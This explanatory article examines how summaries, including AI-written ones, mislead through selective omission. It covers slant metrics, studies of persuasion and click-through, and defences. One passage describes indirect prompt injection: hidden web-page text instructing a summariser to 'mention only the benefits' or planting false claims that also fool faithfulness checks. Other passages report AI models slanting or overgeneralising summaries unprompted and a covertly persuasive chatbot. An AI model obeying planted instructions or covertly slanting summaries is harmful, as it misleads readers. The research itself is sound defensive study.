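# Protecting readers from misleading summaries: full articles, labels, source links and automatic checks

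## How a summary can mislead without saying anything false

Adversarial summarisation is writing a summary, by hand or by machine, to give readers a wrong or slanted idea of the source text (the article, report or record being summarised). Every summary leaves out most of its source text, so whoever chooses what to keep can change what the source seems to say without stating anything false. Such a change, made by omitting or reordering material, is called a context shift.

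Selective quotation is old, and its automated version goes back to *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation* (Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni, 2021), which describes a tool that turned one news article into either a liberal or a conservative summary using only the article's own sentences. AI models now summarise news, meetings and company reports, and they can slant a summary without being asked to. A reader who checks a slanted summary sentence by sentence against the source may find nothing wrong with it. This is a difficulty for all the proposed defences, which include reading the full article, warning labels, records of a text's origin, links back to the source, automatic checks and legal duties.

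### The bus-lane article

An invented example makes the problem easier to measure. Suppose a local newspaper reports on a planned bus lane in ten sentences, four of them favourable to the plan, four unfavourable and two neutral:

1. The city council votes on 12 May on a permanent bus lane along Mill Road. (neutral)
2. During a six-month trial, buses on the road ran four minutes faster on average. (for)
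3. Bus passenger numbers rose by 12% over the same period. (for)
4. Eleven of the road's forty shops reported lower takings. (against)
5. Car journeys at rush hour took three minutes longer. (against)
6. Ambulance crews used the lane to get past queues. (for)
7. The permanent lane would remove 60 parking spaces. (against)
8. A regional fund would pay two thirds of the building costs. (for)
9. Residents of two side streets counted more through traffic. (against)
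10. The lane would run for 1.8 kilometres, from the station to the hospital. (neutral)

A supporter of the lane posts a summary made of sentences 2, 3 and 6. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the trial went well and left nobody worse off.

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source text supports. Here the source supports all three statements, so faithfulness is 100%. If the supporter had added an invented claim that shop takings rose, faithfulness would have dropped to three out of four, or 75%, and a fact-checker would have had an unsupported claim to catch.

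Skew is the share of a summary's points that favour one side, minus that side's share of the points in the source text. All three points in the summary favour the lane (100%), compared with four of the ten in the article (40%), so the skew is 100 − 40 = +60 percentage points. An opponent who posted sentences 4, 5 and 7 would produce a skew of 60 points in the other direction, also with perfect faithfulness. A summary with two points for, two against and one neutral would have a skew of zero. A three-sentence summary cannot reach zero. One sentence of each kind gives each side 33.3%, a skew of −6.7 points, so small values mean little when the summary is short.

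The idea of skew has a precedent in fairness research. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed "ratio fairness", the principle that a summary should keep the source's proportions of views. In most of their tests, they counted a group as under-represented if its share of the summary fell below 80% of its share of the source. If we apply that rule to points instead of words, opponents of the bus lane need at least 32% of the points in the summary. The supporter's version includes none of their points and fails, while the version with one sentence of each kind just passes. In the study, summaries written by people often failed too, and GPT-4's summaries of Amazon product reviews failed about 74% of the time. The Amazon test was demanding, though, because each star rating, from one to five, had to keep its share.

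Skew counts points without weighing them, so a summary that pairs the best argument for the lane with the weakest one against it can be slanted and still score close to zero. Someone also has to judge which side a sentence favours. Sentence 8 counts as favourable because a regional fund pays two thirds of the cost, but a taxpayer might focus on the remaining third. And skew only compares the summary with the article, so if the reporter had spoken only to bus passengers, a summary with zero skew would repeat that imbalance.

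### Fabrication, honest compression and contextomy

Most work on misinformation concerns invented facts, but Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. Yi sorted 2,052 misleading claims from fact-checking organisations' files by the main way each misled, using labels that an AI model proposed and people checked. Fabrication or alteration accounted for 330 claims, and omission or selective presentation for 361. Unsupported inference and exaggeration were each more common than either of these. The claims were public claims, not summaries, and fact-checkers choose what they examine, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs in everyday reading. They do show that omission is not rare, even in fact-checkers' files.

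*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives a typical example: a city's spending on "administration" rose by 20% in a year. The figure is accurate, but the increase came mostly from reclassifying the budget category, and a reader who doesn't know that will picture new offices and staff. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open a story. One preview presented an immigration operation as a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the full article focused on public worry about aggressive tactics against ordinary immigrants. Li and colleagues call the result "interpretation drift" and found that it usually came from a local gap, such as missing background, and seldom from a complete change of frame.

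Summaries are meant to leave things out. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) defined a summary as a reduction of the source by selecting or generalising what is important in it. She argued that importance depends on who will read the summary, in what situation and for what purpose, and she regarded the general-purpose summary as an illusion. A shopkeepers' newsletter might reasonably condense the bus-lane article to sentences 4 and 7, on takings and parking. That summary has a skew of +60 points for the "against" side, the same as the partisan version. But if the newsletter prints it under the heading "What the bus lane would mean for shops", readers know how the editor chose the sentences and are not deceived.

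Honest compression therefore differs from adversarial summarisation in the maker's aim and in how they present the result. The maker of a slanted summary presents it as a stand-in for the whole article. Neither faithfulness nor skew can establish what the maker intended. A high skew is a reason to look at the source, but it does not prove bad faith.

Quoting out of context can mislead in a similar way. The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word "contextomy" to describe how Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi weekly *Der Stürmer*, printed truncated passages from the Talmud so that they seemed to recommend greed and murder. Film advertising has milder cases, such as the publicity for the 1995 thriller *Se7en*, which quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman's phrase "a small masterpiece". He had written it about the opening credits, and gave the film a B−. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context*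 applies the term only to quotations whose meaning changes when the context is removed, since all quotation is out of context in some sense. Experiments suggest that the false impression can persist even after readers see the full quotation.

Contextomy changes the meaning of a passage. The bus-lane summary keeps the meaning of each passage but distorts the reader's picture of the whole article. Sentence 2, for example, still means only that buses ran four minutes faster, which they did. The two practices can overlap, since a slanted summary may contain clipped quotations. But a reader who looks up each sentence in its original context will catch a contextomy and may still miss a slanted selection.

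### A tool that picked real sentences

Jachim and colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago built the *Out-of-Context Summarizer*, an extractive tool, meaning that it makes summaries from sentences copied unchanged from the source text. Ordinary extractive programs score each sentence in an article for importance, for instance by how often its words recur in the article, and keep the sentences that score highest. Jachim and colleagues also considered how closely each sentence resembled the prose of a partisan outlet. They trained a classifier to distinguish sentences from *Breitbart*, on the American right, from sentences from *Vox*, on the left. Sentences that were both central to the article and similar to *Breitbart*'s ranked highest for the conservative summary, and central sentences similar to *Vox*'s ranked highest for the liberal one. The operator could set how strongly the political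 lean counted.

Their main illustration is an article from *The Hill*, an outlet they treated as centrist, entitled "Why Congress should provide sustained funding in elections".

| | Liberal-leaning summary | Conservative-leaning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Election workers | Praise for their "heroic efforts" | A passing reference to recruiting poll workers |
| Congress | Deadlocked over emergency money; lawmakers of both parties owe elections steady funding | Responsible for safe and sufficiently funded elections; the need for federal help had been clear for months |
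| Private money | Filled some of the gaps, but paying for elections should not fall to businesses, nonprofits or the wealthy | Played "a critical role" in making the elections possible |

Both summaries keep the view that Congress should pay, but they treat the private donors differently. The conservative version omits the sentence about who should not have to fund elections and ends with what the donors achieved, so a reader could think the article favors private funding. The pair is a weaker demonstration than it looks. The article was an opinion piece in *The Hill* that argued for one side from the start, so the tool was not slanting a neutral text. The article's title also appeared above both summaries and revealed its argument.

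A second pair of summaries, from a news report on the 2021 COVID-19 relief bill, differ more. The liberal summary covers the $1,400 cheques and the $300 weekly unemployment payments. The conservative summary covers the narrow 220–211 House vote and contrasts the bill with earlier relief measures, which had passed with support from both parties. Each gives true facts about the bill but leaves out what the other reports. Even in this pair the selection was clumsy, because the liberal summary opens with a complaint about the bill's size from Jared Golden, the only Democrat who voted against it that day.

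Such slips affect how readers understand the tool's accuracy figures. Jachim and colleagues report 93% precision and 93% recall "when summarizing politically-centered articles". The figures measure how well the classifier identified the outlet behind 859 sentences from *Breitbart* and *Vox* that it had not seen before, but the wording sounds like a success rate for slanted summaries. Precision is the share of sentences assigned to an outlet that really came from it, and recall is the share of an outlet's sentences that the classifier recognised. The test included no sentences from *The Hill*, and nobody scored a finished summary. For articles on COVID-19, the classifier found every *Breitbart* sentence, but only 58% of the sentences it labelled *Breitbart* came from that outlet.

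Matching an outlet is also not the same as matching a political view. Jachim and colleagues concede that the classifier also picked up differences in house style. They tested it on a sentence they had written themselves, which attacked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's "terrible green new deal" as a threat to "our way of life". The classifier gave an 87.8% probability of *Breitbart*, based mostly on the words "life" and "way".

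Jachim and colleagues showed that a simple program can produce opposed summaries from true sentences, but they left experiments with readers to future work, so their study doesn't show whether those summaries change anyone's mind. They make a good case that the method is hard to spot. A suspicious reader who searched the original article would find every sentence there. Software that rates emotional tone also scored the summaries of the *Hill* articles almost the same, giving 49.0 to the ordinary summaries, 49.6 to the liberal set and 46.3 to the conservative set, on a scale where anything under 50 counts as negative. The researchers suggested reading the whole article, though they had little confidence that people would do so.

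Extractive summaries can also mislead when nobody intends it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports a human evaluation of 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive programs made from 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. At least one of five kinds of fault appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of the faults were broken connections between pieces of text. For example, a summary of a story about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if the climbers had died in a clean-up. In 4.9% of the summaries, the sentences were connected correctly but the selection was still misleading. The bus-lane summary has this last fault, which proofreading is least likely to find.

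### Summaries in new words

Current AI models mostly write abstractive summaries, which put the source into new words. This widens the problem in several ways, most obviously by making slanted summaries easier to produce. In 2021 this took a collection of partisan articles and some programming, but today anyone can ask a chatbot in one line for the case in favour of the bus lane. Jachim and colleagues anticipated this and sketched an abstractive version of their tool. They started with official American health advice about allergic reactions to a COVID-19 vaccine and added sentences from the same agency's other pages until the reaction seemed more serious than in the original. They also noted that adding an invented death would be only a small further change.

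A summary written in new words can also slant a story through word choice. One summary of the bus-lane story might read, "The trial sped up buses and drew new passengers, though some shopkeepers complained." It makes two points for the lane and one against, a skew of about +27, which is much milder than the first summary's. But eleven shops reported lower takings, and "complained" conveys their discontent while leaving out their loss of income. This is framing, the choice of emphasis and wording that influences how people understand facts. A checker might well pass the sentence as faithful, and readers can't search the article for it because it is newly written.

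Summaries easily lose qualifications. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini condense the management discussion in 300 quarterly filings by large American companies to about 4% of its length. Two other AI models then judged whether the company's outlook was good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary. The verdict changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when the same models reread the full text. The summaries were fluent and plausible, but they left out much of the context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries.

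Lee and colleagues tested whether missing context caused the changes by restoring the lost caveats to the summaries that had changed a verdict. The original verdict returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts from the filing. So lost context explains a good part of the change, but apparently not all of it. All the judges were AI models, and human investors may react differently.

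Older models also change the framing of what they summarize. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the original interviews and product reviews and found that the framing differed in 14.5–16% of cases for most models and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that AI news summaries often contain more framing than those written by people.

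### Where the slant enters

The summary built from sentences 2, 3 and 6 could have come about in very different ways, and a reader could not tell from the text which one it was.

The person who posts a misleading summary may have slanted it on purpose. A campaigner can pick the sentences by hand, or tell an AI tool which side to favour. Less obviously, the campaigner can ask several tools for a neutral summary and post the one that most favours their side. Lee and colleagues found that models skewed the verdict on the same company differently, some towards optimism and others towards pessimism. The campaigner introduces a slant by choosing among the summaries, even though each may have been a fair attempt at neutrality.

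An AI summarising tool can also introduce a slant that nobody asked for, called a latent bias. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 openly available models sets of news articles that included left, centre and right views, and asked only for a comprehensive summary. The models underrepresented centrist views and overrepresented partisan ones, and larger models were not reliably better.

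Some latent bias does not start out as political. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, distinguished "inclusion bias", the systematic omission of speakers, from "hallucination bias", their systematic misrepresentation. The AI models in their study regularly left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties better than others.

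A summarizing tool can skew the bus-lane article just by neglecting the middle, even if it wasn't designed to favor either side. Three of the article's four objections are in sentences 4 to 7. A tool that drew only on the first three and last three sentences would include three points for the lane, one against and two neutral. The supporters' share would rise by 10 percentage points compared with the full article, and the opponents' share would fall by 23.

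Finally, someone can plant material in the source for the tool to pick up. A web page may contain text that people do not see, such as white letters on a white background, but that a summarising program still reads. That text can be an instruction to the program ("mention only the benefits") or extra content. Security researchers call the use of hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. In a milder version without hidden text, a press officer who knows that a tool tends to skip the middle of long documents can put the bad news there.

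Text planted in an article can distort both the summary and the measures used to check it. Suppose an invisible line in the bus-lane article claims that shop takings rose during the trial, and the tool repeats it. If the checker compares the summary with the page as the tool read it, it will find support for the claim, and the faithfulness score will still be 100%. The person who posts the summary may be honest, and the tool may be working as its makers intended. Readers who check the article will not see the claim, because only machines can read the hidden line.

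## How much slanted summaries change what readers think

Jachim and colleagues never tested their slanted summaries on readers. Other researchers have since tested summaries written by AI models, and found that one accurate but slanted summary moves average opinion a little, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 of a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effective defence would have to undo a shift of about this size.

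### Accurate accounts of two protests

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. The rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher for the default version. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data and told it to write from that standpoint. All the versions were factually accurate.

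Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version read | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
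| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 puts the average reader of the liberal version to the left of 61% of the Wikipedia readers, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average reader of the default version is to the left of about 56%, and the average reader of the conservative version is to the right of about 55%. When the average answer rises by 0.10, the averages don't show whether one reader in ten moved a full step along the scale while the rest stayed put, or everyone moved a tenth of a step.

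Shu and colleagues distinguish latent bias from "prompting bias", which comes from a user's instructions. In their experiment, latent bias had about half the effect of a requested liberal slant and about the same effect as a requested conservative slant. But the result for latent bias is the least certain of the three. The default version, which tested latent bias, had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately, and a further statistical test moderately favoured "no effect" in each group. Small effects are harder to detect in small groups, so the overall result may still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

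The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts (0.21 points for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives). The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced weaker texts. The choice of events could also matter, since both were protests that liberals might sympathise with.

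GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended towards a liberal framing. But the researchers tested only the two original events on readers, used only one model, and had no comparison group that read nothing. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise, so 3.47 is the average opinion of participants who read Wikipedia, not a neutral starting point.

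### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

An experiment with search pages comes closer to the bus-lane case. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the page. GPT-4o wrote these summaries from the headlines and snippets, and was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw only the results.

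If every point in such a summary favours one side, its skew is 100 − 33 = 67 percentage points, slightly more than the 60 points for the bus-lane supporter's summary. The summary drew only on the page, so it gave readers no information that the control group lacked. Some of the material was false, so a summary could accurately reflect the results and still contain untrue statements. Xu and colleagues corrected the false material with participants at the end.

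The researchers used six-point scales to measure participants' attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it, and their support for a related policy. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's side, compared with the control group.

| | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

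The shifts in attitude had effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.27, close to the effect of the liberal version in the history experiment. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries changed all three outcomes, but they base this on tests that pooled the two kinds of summary. Taken alone, the benefits-only summaries changed what people thought of raw milk or sweeteners but did not clearly change what they planned to do or which policies they supported. The difference between the two kinds was not significant, so we can't tell from these data whether warnings persuade better than praise.

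The summary's position mattered less. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but when the researchers looked at the two versions separately, only the harms-only version showed this clearly. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support, so moving the summary further down the page may not solve the problem.

Benefits-only summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, while familiarity made little consistent difference to the influence of harms-only summaries. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have affected the ratings. People who generally trusted AI were also more easily influenced on several measures. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports a weak link between already knowing more about AI and being less affected by a biased model.

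Participants could read the headlines and snippets under the summary, but they could not open the results. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided summary shifts opinion even when opposing headlines are on the same page, but not what would have happened if people had opened an article. It is also unclear how carefully participants read the headlines, since half of them finished the whole study, including the questionnaire, in under five minutes.

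### Changes of tone, and a shopping experiment

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) examined how often ordinary tools produce a slant that could have such effects. Their paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, is an early version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They studied language models' summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and the American radio network NPR. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text and summary positive, negative or neutral, and a change of label counted as a change of framing.

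The rates given earlier, about 15% for most models, were for product reviews. For interviews, the rates were between 21.9% and 26.2%. During peer review, the researchers added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Qwen3-4B changed the framing of 27.8% of the product reviews and 45.9% of the interviews, while Gemma-3-27B changed the framing of 26.5% and 41.9%. All the models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems. Still, the newer models did worse than most of the older ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

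Most of the changes were mild. In the original four models, the most common change for interviews was from negative to neutral (8.9–13.1% of summaries), followed by neutral to negative. For reviews, it was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

The labels are also crude. One reviewer of a Samsung tablet first called it fun and useful, then complained about its storage, and finally returned it. GPT-3.5's summary kept a clause of praise and then listed the faults. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counted as a change of framing, although a buyer might think the summary conveyed the reviewer's verdict roughly correctly. A peer reviewer of the paper similarly objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, but the method forces a single label on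 them.

The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* added an experiment with people, which became the paper's best-known result. It reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who saw summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, so people were about 60% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary.

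That is far larger than anything in the other experiments, probably in large part because the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes of framing, such as negative to positive. Such reversals are rare, so the result shows how shoppers respond when a summary gets the tone badly wrong, not how they respond to an average summary. In the audit, summaries of reviews usually erred by toning down praise, which might reduce sales. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the purchase rate for positive summaries as 83.7%, but participants spent no money. Nobody read a short, balanced summary for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slant from the effect of brevity.

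### Science summaries that lose their limits

A summary can also mislead by making a finding sound more general than it is. If the bus-lane article says that buses on one road ran four minutes faster "during a six-month trial", a summary might say that "bus lanes make buses faster".

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original texts in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the AI summaries had an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations. Peters and Chin-Yee call this "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries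 did too, a little under three times the human rate.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) reports that generalised conclusions were about 2.6 times as likely in summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 as in the original abstracts, nine times as likely with ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as likely with Llama 3.3. (These are probably odds ratios as well.) Instructions to stay faithful to the source roughly doubled the likelihood of a generalised conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary. Anthropic's Claude models were the most faithful.

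One summary turned the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into a description of an "effective and safe treatment". Being better than placebo does not show that a drug is safe, so the summary could mislead a doctor who relied on it. However, Peters and Chin-Yee measured texts and did not test doctors or other readers. Their figures show how often readers might meet an overgeneralised summary, but not how many would believe it. The figures also cover only models available by early 2025.

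### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In the experiments so far, researchers gave a slanted text to people who had agreed to read it. The effects may differ when people use AI for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

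The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, which moved it by 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The confidence interval for the covert campaign's shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

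One obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many everyday connections and had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Even for people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

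These results are reassuring about chatbots that can only raise politics when a conversation allows it, but less reassuring about summaries. Someone who asks for a summary of the bus-lane article has already chosen the topic, so a slanted tool does not have to introduce it. A smaller experiment within the same project is closer to this situation. In the third week of ordinary use, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, between the effects of the default and liberal summaries in the history experiment. So the field experiment and the laboratory studies do not really conflict. Slanted material has a modest effect when people are already considering the topic, and very little when it has to be introduced into conversations about something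 else.

Results from openly persuasive chatbots do not transfer easily to summaries either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds, and traced the advantage to how much information the models could deliver quickly. Coached experts could match a model limited to human speed and message length. A three-sentence summary holds too little information to gain much of that advantage.

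Requiring the truth can weaken persuasion, but it may do little to protect readers from slanted summaries. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when told to provide only accurate information. Little accurate evidence exists for a false theory, but the bus-lane article contains four true points for each side, so having to stick to the facts does not hinder a campaigner.

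Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has had much effect outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if it worked as well in the world as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and he finds no evidence of that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that the ability to persuade is hard to turn into real influence. The lack of visible results is a good argument against large effects but a weaker one against shifts of a point or two, which would be hard to separate from everything else that moves public opinion.

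A company that deliberately slants its product also risks losing customers. Participants who used the covert chatbot were somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This risk may not limit latent bias, because a default summary contains no argument for a position and the company may not know that it is slanted.

### Whether small shifts last or add up

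Shu et al. and Xu et al. measured opinion only once, just after people had read the summaries. If the effect disappears by the next morning, readers need little protection. The best evidence on how long it lasts comes from the conversations about social media, where the shift in opinion was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101, about 60% of that, three weeks later. A conversation probably leaves a stronger impression than a short summary, so the effect of a summary may fade faster.

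The effect in the basic-income results may have faded faster. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days, and 0.034 in the whole sample. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people's own behaviour during the experiment determined their group.

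The effect did not build up over time either. In seven weekly surveys, the covert group never differed significantly from the others, and the estimates showed no clear upward trend. Participants were also divided into thirds by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations had offered. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. However, two conversations in eight weeks is little exposure, and someone who reads AI summaries of the news every day would get far more.

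As a rough calculation, suppose each encounter with a slanted summary shifts readers' views by 0.168 standard deviations and 60% of any shift survives every three weeks. With one encounter every three weeks, the total shift would level off at 0.168 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.42 standard deviations. With one a week, it would pass 1.0, more than even the open conversations achieved. That seems implausible, so repeated encounters probably add less and less. Hearing again that the buses ran faster does little to change the views of a reader who has already heard it. Nobody has yet run an experiment with regular readers of slanted summaries over several months, which would settle the matter.

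Even if the effect doesn't build up, a small effect can matter if many people read the summary. Suppose the town is evenly split on the bus lane, and the supporter's summary has the same effect as the liberal version in the history experiment. Support among its readers would rise from 50% to about 61%. If one voter in ten read it, support in the whole town would rise to 51.1%. An opponent's summary with the same reach would cancel that gain.

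Now suppose that half the town reads about the lane through a single AI tool, with a latent bias towards the lane as strong as that of the default summaries. Support would rise to about 56% among those readers and 52.8% across the town, with no rival summary to offset the shift. If they read the summaries three weeks before the vote and 60% of the shift remained, support would be about 51.7%. That would be enough to win the vote, but a poll of 1,000 residents could easily fail to detect the shift because its margin of error is about three points.

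## Whether readers open the full article

Anyone who opened the bus-lane article would find what the supporter's summary left out, including the lost shop takings and the slower car journeys. Jachim and colleagues therefore thought that reading the whole article might be one of the best defences against a slanted summary, whether or not the slant was deliberate. They added that this is "easier said than done", and called comparing a summary with its article by hand a "tedious task".

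Jachim and colleagues also discussed defences that require less effort from the reader. A platform can cover a post with a warning, or interrupt people who are about to share an article they haven't opened. Software could check whether a summary departs from the context of its source. Twitter was already trying out volunteer fact-checkers and a system of strikes that led to a ban. They expected measures like these to help somewhat against their own tool, but they tested none of them, and they cautioned that warning people about particular content can make them cling harder to what they already believe. Strikes and fact-checks would also do little against the bus-lane summary, because it contains no false statement.

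Reading the full article protects someone from a misleading summary only if four things are true:

1. The reader opens the source text.
2. The reader gets as far as the material that the summary left out.
3. Reading that material corrects the impression the summary gave.
4. The source text is itself sound.

If each of these four conditions held independently in 70% of cases, full reading would protect only about 24% of readers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). People open articles at rates far below 70%.

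### Sharing without opening

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed the largest dataset on sharing, more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person sharing the link had not clicked it.

People with strong political views shared links unopened more than neutral users did. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, both liberals and conservatives were also more likely to share a link unopened when its politics were closer to their own. If the same holds for local politics, residents who already want the bus lane are the least likely to check a summary that favours it.

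The sample contains only links that Americans shared more than 100 times, so the results may not apply to a local newspaper story with a few dozen shares. A missing click also doesn't prove that the person hadn't read the article, since they might have read it on the newspaper's site first.

An older, more famous figure is much weaker evidence. In 2016, researchers estimated that nobody clicked on 59% of the links to five large news outlets that people posted on Twitter. News sites and campaigners turned this into the claim that most people share articles without reading them. Lumley (2018), in *Read me first?*, points out that the study measured whether anyone clicked a link, not whether the person who posted it had read the story. Most of the unclicked links probably went to obscure articles that nobody retweeted. The unclicked links made up only about 15% of the shares in the study.

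### Clicking through from AI summaries

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short answers written by an AI model, on many of its search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examines the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

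The summaries may not have caused the difference Pew found. Long searches and questions produce summaries more often than short searches, and someone with a simple question may need only a one-sentence answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page when they originally searched in March. Google said the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" (PPC Land, 2025).

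A later experiment removes most of the doubt about cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed their searches for two weeks each in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, a browser extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google's normal pages. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

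| | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center: visits that ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |

The click rates differ partly because Pew counted only the next page each person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click and recruited active desktop users. The relative drops are closer, at 47% in Pew's data and 38% in the experiment. PPC Land (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper gives 39.8%. For searches that would not have triggered an Overview, the experiment's two groups clicked about equally often, which is evidence that the Overviews caused the drop.

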